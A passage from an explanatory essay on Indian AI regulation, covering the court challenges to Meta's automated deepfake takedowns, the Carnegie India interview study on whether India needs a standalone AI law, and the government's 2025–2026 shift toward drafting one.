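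Some of the restrictions look like mistakes. Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October 2026. It also blocked two reels by the legal news site LiveLaw about proceedings in the Supreme Court. LiveLaw challenged the automated-removal rule in the Delhi High Court and asked for its reels to be restored. On 19 November the court issued notice, calling on the other side to respond (LiveLaw, 2026).

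Six days later Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, filed a second challenge, against Meta and the government. Jain's petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India between 29 September and 23 November, including a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation. Jain argues that they all contained the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) reports the allegation that Meta uses his name and photograph as keywords for blocking.

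The cause may be less deliberate. If the authorities order the removal of a post that combines an ordinary photograph of Gandhi with an unlawful caption, a tool that matches only the photograph will also remove the birthday greeting that uses it. This is a guess, and it would not explain the removal of posts that contain only Gandhi's name. Either way, a tool that removes the greeting goes beyond "exactly identical" content. The court could find that Meta has misapplied the rule, that the rule itself is unlawful, or both.

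Sinha contrasts the rule with the government's older power to block content, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) because it was limited to narrow grounds and came with reasoned orders and a chance to be heard. According to the petition, Meta's notices to the Youth Congress cited "legal requirements" but no particular order, so the person affected has nothing specific to contest.

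Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. It argued that Jain should first have gone to its grievance officer, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). The court will take up the case again on 18 January 2027. Both petitions challenge the duty to remove copies automatically, so the labelling rules for deepfakes could remain in place even if the petitioners win completely.

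## Arguments for and against a separate AI law

The deepfake rules of February 2026 were India's first binding obligations specific to AI, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. They cover one problem and one type of business. People in India were debating whether the country also needed a separate AI law for all sectors long before Vaishnaw came out in favour of one. The most detailed record of that debate is the 2024 study by Mohanty and Sahu for Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi.

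### Seventeen interviews

Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 people who work on AI policy in India, including senior officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They kept the interviewees anonymous and also drew on documents and several months of public and closed-door discussions. Nobody they spoke to in industry supported a standalone AI law. Most people in civil society, which in the study includes academics and lawyers as well as activists, also opposed a comprehensive law for the time being. Some lawyers wanted to apply existing laws first, while others wanted a separate law for AI's unintended effects.

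Such a small sample is useful for collecting arguments but not for measuring how common they are. The study does not give the number of interviewees from each group or explain how it chose them. Even if Mohanty and Sahu had picked six people from industry at random and none had favoured a law, that result would be compatible with up to 39% of the industry favouring one, at the usual 95% confidence level. The interviewees were also all specialists. Some civil society representatives complained that women, gig workers and other marginalised groups needed more of a say.

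The study also came out a year before the government's AI Governance Guidelines and 15 months before the deepfake rules, so the opposition it found to a law "at least for now" may not have lasted.

### Whether existing laws cover the harms

Opponents of a separate law argue that India already has most of the laws it needs. Mohanty and Sahu list provisions that could apply when someone circulates a deepfake of a person without that person's permission.

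| Harm | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Cheating by impersonation | IT Act, section 66D; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, section 319 |
| Transmitting obscene material | IT Act, sections 67A and 67B |
| Damage to reputation | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, section 356 |
| A platform's lack of due diligence | IT Act, section 79, with rule 3 of the IT Rules |

Cloning a bank manager's voice to get money out of a customer fits the first row of the table, and a sexually explicit fake fits the second. The deepfake video of Rashmika Mandanna in a lift is harder to place because it wasn't sexually explicit and does not seem to have cheated anyone of money, which leaves only defamation. Delhi Police instead treated the case as forgery and identity theft, which are not in the table, and arrested a suspect. Existing criminal law seems to cover the makers of most harmful deepfakes.

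Courts have also used existing law to order platforms to remove deepfakes. Nadkarni reports that in July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after a complaint by the MP Raghav Chadha. In August, according to Nadkarni, the Bombay High Court acted against fakes that linked a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, to impropriety over an ethanol programme. The court also asked why platforms could not deal with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court. This is a serious objection to relying on existing law, because few people can afford a High Court case. The two-hour limit in the 2026 IT Rules addresses these problems of access and speed more directly than a general AI statute would.

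Health data is a harder test of whether existing laws are enough. One expert in the Carnegie India study described a hospital that collects a patient's data for a diagnosis and then reuses it to train an AI model without telling the patient. The study's table of applicable laws lists the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and the IT Act for this kind of misuse. Under the data protection Act, consent covers only the purpose the patient agreed to, so consent to a diagnosis does not cover training a model. But the Act does not take full effect until 13 May 2027. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law Policy 2026* reports that MeitY may bring some of it into force earlier.

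Even then, the hospital might invoke the Act's exemption for research, which can apply if nobody uses the data to make a decision about the individual patient. The patient would also have to discover the reuse, and withdrawing consent afterward would not remove what the model had already learned from the data. Mohanty and Sahu quote the view that "consent-based regimes break down completely in the AI context". "Completely" is too strong, since the Act forbids the simplest version of this case, but patients can't act on a violation they don't know about.

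Existing law has a clearer gap in hiring. The study lists four Acts for discrimination by AI recruitment tools, which protect people with disabilities, transgender people, women, and members of historically oppressed castes and tribes. None of the four clearly applies if a private company's software rejects applicants because of their religion. The same gap exists when a person makes the decision, so a general law against discrimination would fill it better than a law about AI.

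### Cost, obsolescence and competition

The second premise is that nobody has shown a market failure serious enough to justify the cost of a law. A market failure is a harm that competition does not correct, for example because companies know things that their customers cannot find out. Nobody has estimated what an AI law would cost Indian businesses. Mohanty and Sahu cite the European Commission's estimate that the EU's AI Act would cost €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, which is only 0.01% to 0.02% of the EU's GDP. But fixed costs are a greater burden for a ten-person start-up than for a bank. Executives also feared "psychological costs" and cited the Apprentices Act of 1961, which gives officials wide discretion to impose fines.

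Waiting for evidence is a problem because some of it will not appear until a law requires companies to produce it. The lender in the earlier example has no reason to publish how often its system rejects women compared with men. Mohanty and Sahu partly accept this, since they suggest considering transparency duties for certain AI systems. Opponents of a separate law can reply that sectoral regulators could collect the figures without one. The RBI can ask banks for them, but no comparable regulator supervises recruitment.

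Mehra, the professor who saw a U-turn in 2023, argued that a general AI statute would soon be outdated. Europe's experience partly supports this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add provisions on general-purpose models before passing it in 2024.

But without a new law, India would still rely on the IT Act, which dates from 2000. Parliament could instead pass a framework and let MeitY update the details, as the ministry planned for the Digital India Act. That would give the ministry more power, and the permission requirement in its March 2024 advisory is a reason to worry about how it might use that power.

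The fourth premise is that strict rules would slow Indian firms. A start-up founder told Mohanty and Sahu that India's advantage lies in applications built on AI models. Rules for businesses that deploy AI would therefore affect many Indian firms, while rules for developers of the largest models would mostly affect foreign ones. The study also cites a government forecast that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, but the forecast doesn't estimate how much a law would reduce that gain.

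One scholar in the study called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. A law could exempt small firms or cover only high-risk AI. Start-ups have faced sudden demands even without a law. The March 2024 advisory alarmed founders partly because no statute defined what it covered. Mohanty and Sahu report a view that the IT Act helped Indian e-commerce grow, which suggests that clear rules can help an industry as well as burden it.

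### The case for a law

Supporters of a separate law argue that AI creates harms that do not fit existing legal categories. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's definitions of intermediary and publisher were "being stretched too thin". For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might advise a customer to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. If the chatbot service counts as an intermediary, it may try to claim safe harbour for words that no user wrote. If it does not, the IT Rules' due diligence duties do not apply to it, though the customer might still sue for negligence or under consumer law. If one company trained the model, another adapted it, and the pharmacy put it on its website, the IT Act does not clearly divide responsibility among them.

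Mohanty and Sahu would update the IT Act to fix this. But the amended Act would have to cover businesses that never host other people's posts, including the bank with the loan-screening model. Those amendments would amount to an AI law within the IT Act. Whether Parliament amends the Act or passes a separate one therefore matters less than which duties it creates and who enforces them.

Another argument for a law is that self-regulation may not work. Defenders of self-regulation told Mohanty and Sahu that companies keep voluntary promises because doing so helps them win contracts, that voluntary commitments can exist alongside binding rules, and that self-regulation had worked in Indian digital advertising. A critic replied that it "doesn't do much to separate good actors from bad actors". For example, a careless hospital might sign a code and ignore it, and patients could not tell it from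 a hospital that followed the code. Some executives also pointed to a recent industry attempt to write guidelines for generative AI, which failed because the guidelines were too broad and prescriptive.

Mohanty and Sahu still recommended self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months. They also wanted legal provisions that would let the government impose duties such as testing, audits and human oversight if there was evidence of market failure. Without such a power, a company that breaks a voluntary promise may damage its reputation and perhaps lose a contract, but the government can't penalise it for breaking the promise itself.

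An activist in the study said the government's own use of AI "requires immediate intervention" because it is more likely to affect people's legal rights. Someone whom police facial recognition wrongly matches to a suspect cannot switch to another police force the way a shopper who gets bad recommendations can switch stores. The deepfake rules do not cover this use because the police are not an intermediary, and the data protection Act lets the central government exempt its agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

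Government use of AI is likely to grow. Nadkarni reports that after India hosted a summit in February 2026, ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for applying AI. A parliamentary committee report from the Lok Sabha Secretariat (2026) reviews AI's impact on ministries as different as finance and renewable energy.

Opponents of a separate law can reply that the constitution already requires the state to respect equality and personal liberty, and that courts can overturn the state's decisions. In July 2026, according to Nadkarni, the Supreme Court set aside orders by two company law tribunals that had relied on precedents invented by AI. But a suspect may never learn that facial recognition led the police to them, whereas a lawyer can look up a precedent and find that it does not exist. The activist asked for a review of procurement guidelines and of facial recognition in public services,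 which would not need a statute. A law could make such safeguards harder to abandon, but only if it applied to the state, and the exemptions in the data protection Act suggest that the government might exempt itself.

Weak enforcement is a problem for both sides. Mohanty and Sahu's interviewees said the state lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, gave unclear or late guidance, and enforced rules inconsistently. These failings are a good reason to doubt that a new AI law would work, but they also weaken the case for relying on existing laws, which the same state has to enforce. The study proposes either more resources for MeitY or a new regulator. A regulator independent of the ministry, with its own investigative powers, would probably need a statute, and this is perhaps the best argument for passing one.

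### What the government kept and dropped

In December 2024, Vaishnaw said that the government was open to an AI law if there was consensus. On 5 November 2025, MeitY launched the AI Governance Guidelines, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). They contain seven principles and a set of recommendations, none of them binding. Under the guidelines, a new AI Safety Institute is expected to do research, draft standards and test systems for safety (*India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

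In a passage quoted by Singit, the Guidelines conclude that India needs no separate law at this stage "given the current assessment of risks". They recommend enforcing existing laws consistently and making targeted amendments where there are gaps. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said the government would "not be found wanting" if legislation became necessary.

On 19 December, the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that the Guidelines found a "new horizontal AI law", one covering all sectors, unnecessary at this stage. According to the Press Information Bureau, Prasada said the Guidelines relied on existing laws, including the IT Act and the data protection Act, and added no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. He described them as flexible and meant to avoid "stifling innovation", which matches the third and fourth premises. But the data protection Act would not take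 full effect for almost a year and a half, so the government was relying on it to cover harms such as the reuse of health data before patients could use most of its protections.

Vaishnaw dropped the first premise in June 2026, when PTI asked him whether India would pass a dedicated law or keep amending the IT Act. He saw "a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world so much since 2000, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). His reasoning applies the argument about outdated statutes to the IT Act. He kept the fourth premise in a milder form, promising to balance innovation and regulation.

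On 3 July, Krishnan said existing provisions had so far been adequate for concerns such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He gave no timetable, but six days later he said the ministry would begin consultations and drafting.

Cyber security may explain part of the shift. In June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. Nadkarni reports that an RBI deputy governor said the government and regulators were discussing models in the class of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with advanced hacking abilities. The RBI did not need an AI law to act, which supports the case against one. But it has power only over the institutions it regulates, and hackers can use the same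 models against others, such as hospitals.

When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on 8 October, he said it should focus on safety. According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution" combining law and technology. The deepfake rules already do this by requiring tools to embed identifying data in their output. He also said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks, so he still saw a role for self-regulation. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) adds skilling and inclusivity to the planned topics, neither of which obviously needs an AI law.

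On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The Guidelines had based their advice on the risks in 2025, so changing it because the risks now seem greater would be consistent with their reasoning. But EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change. He named banking, manufacturing and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. Banks and insurers already have regulators, so a separate law would have to establish whose rules prevail.

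MeitY had still not published the paper as of 6 December. If advanced AI models are changing too fast for a consultation paper to keep up, as MeitY's explanation in Hindustan Times implies, Mehra's worry about a statute seems more justified. A law that set up a regulator and gave it powers might stay relevant longer than one that defined particular technologies, but until MeitY publishes the paper, it is unclear which kind Vaishnaw wants.
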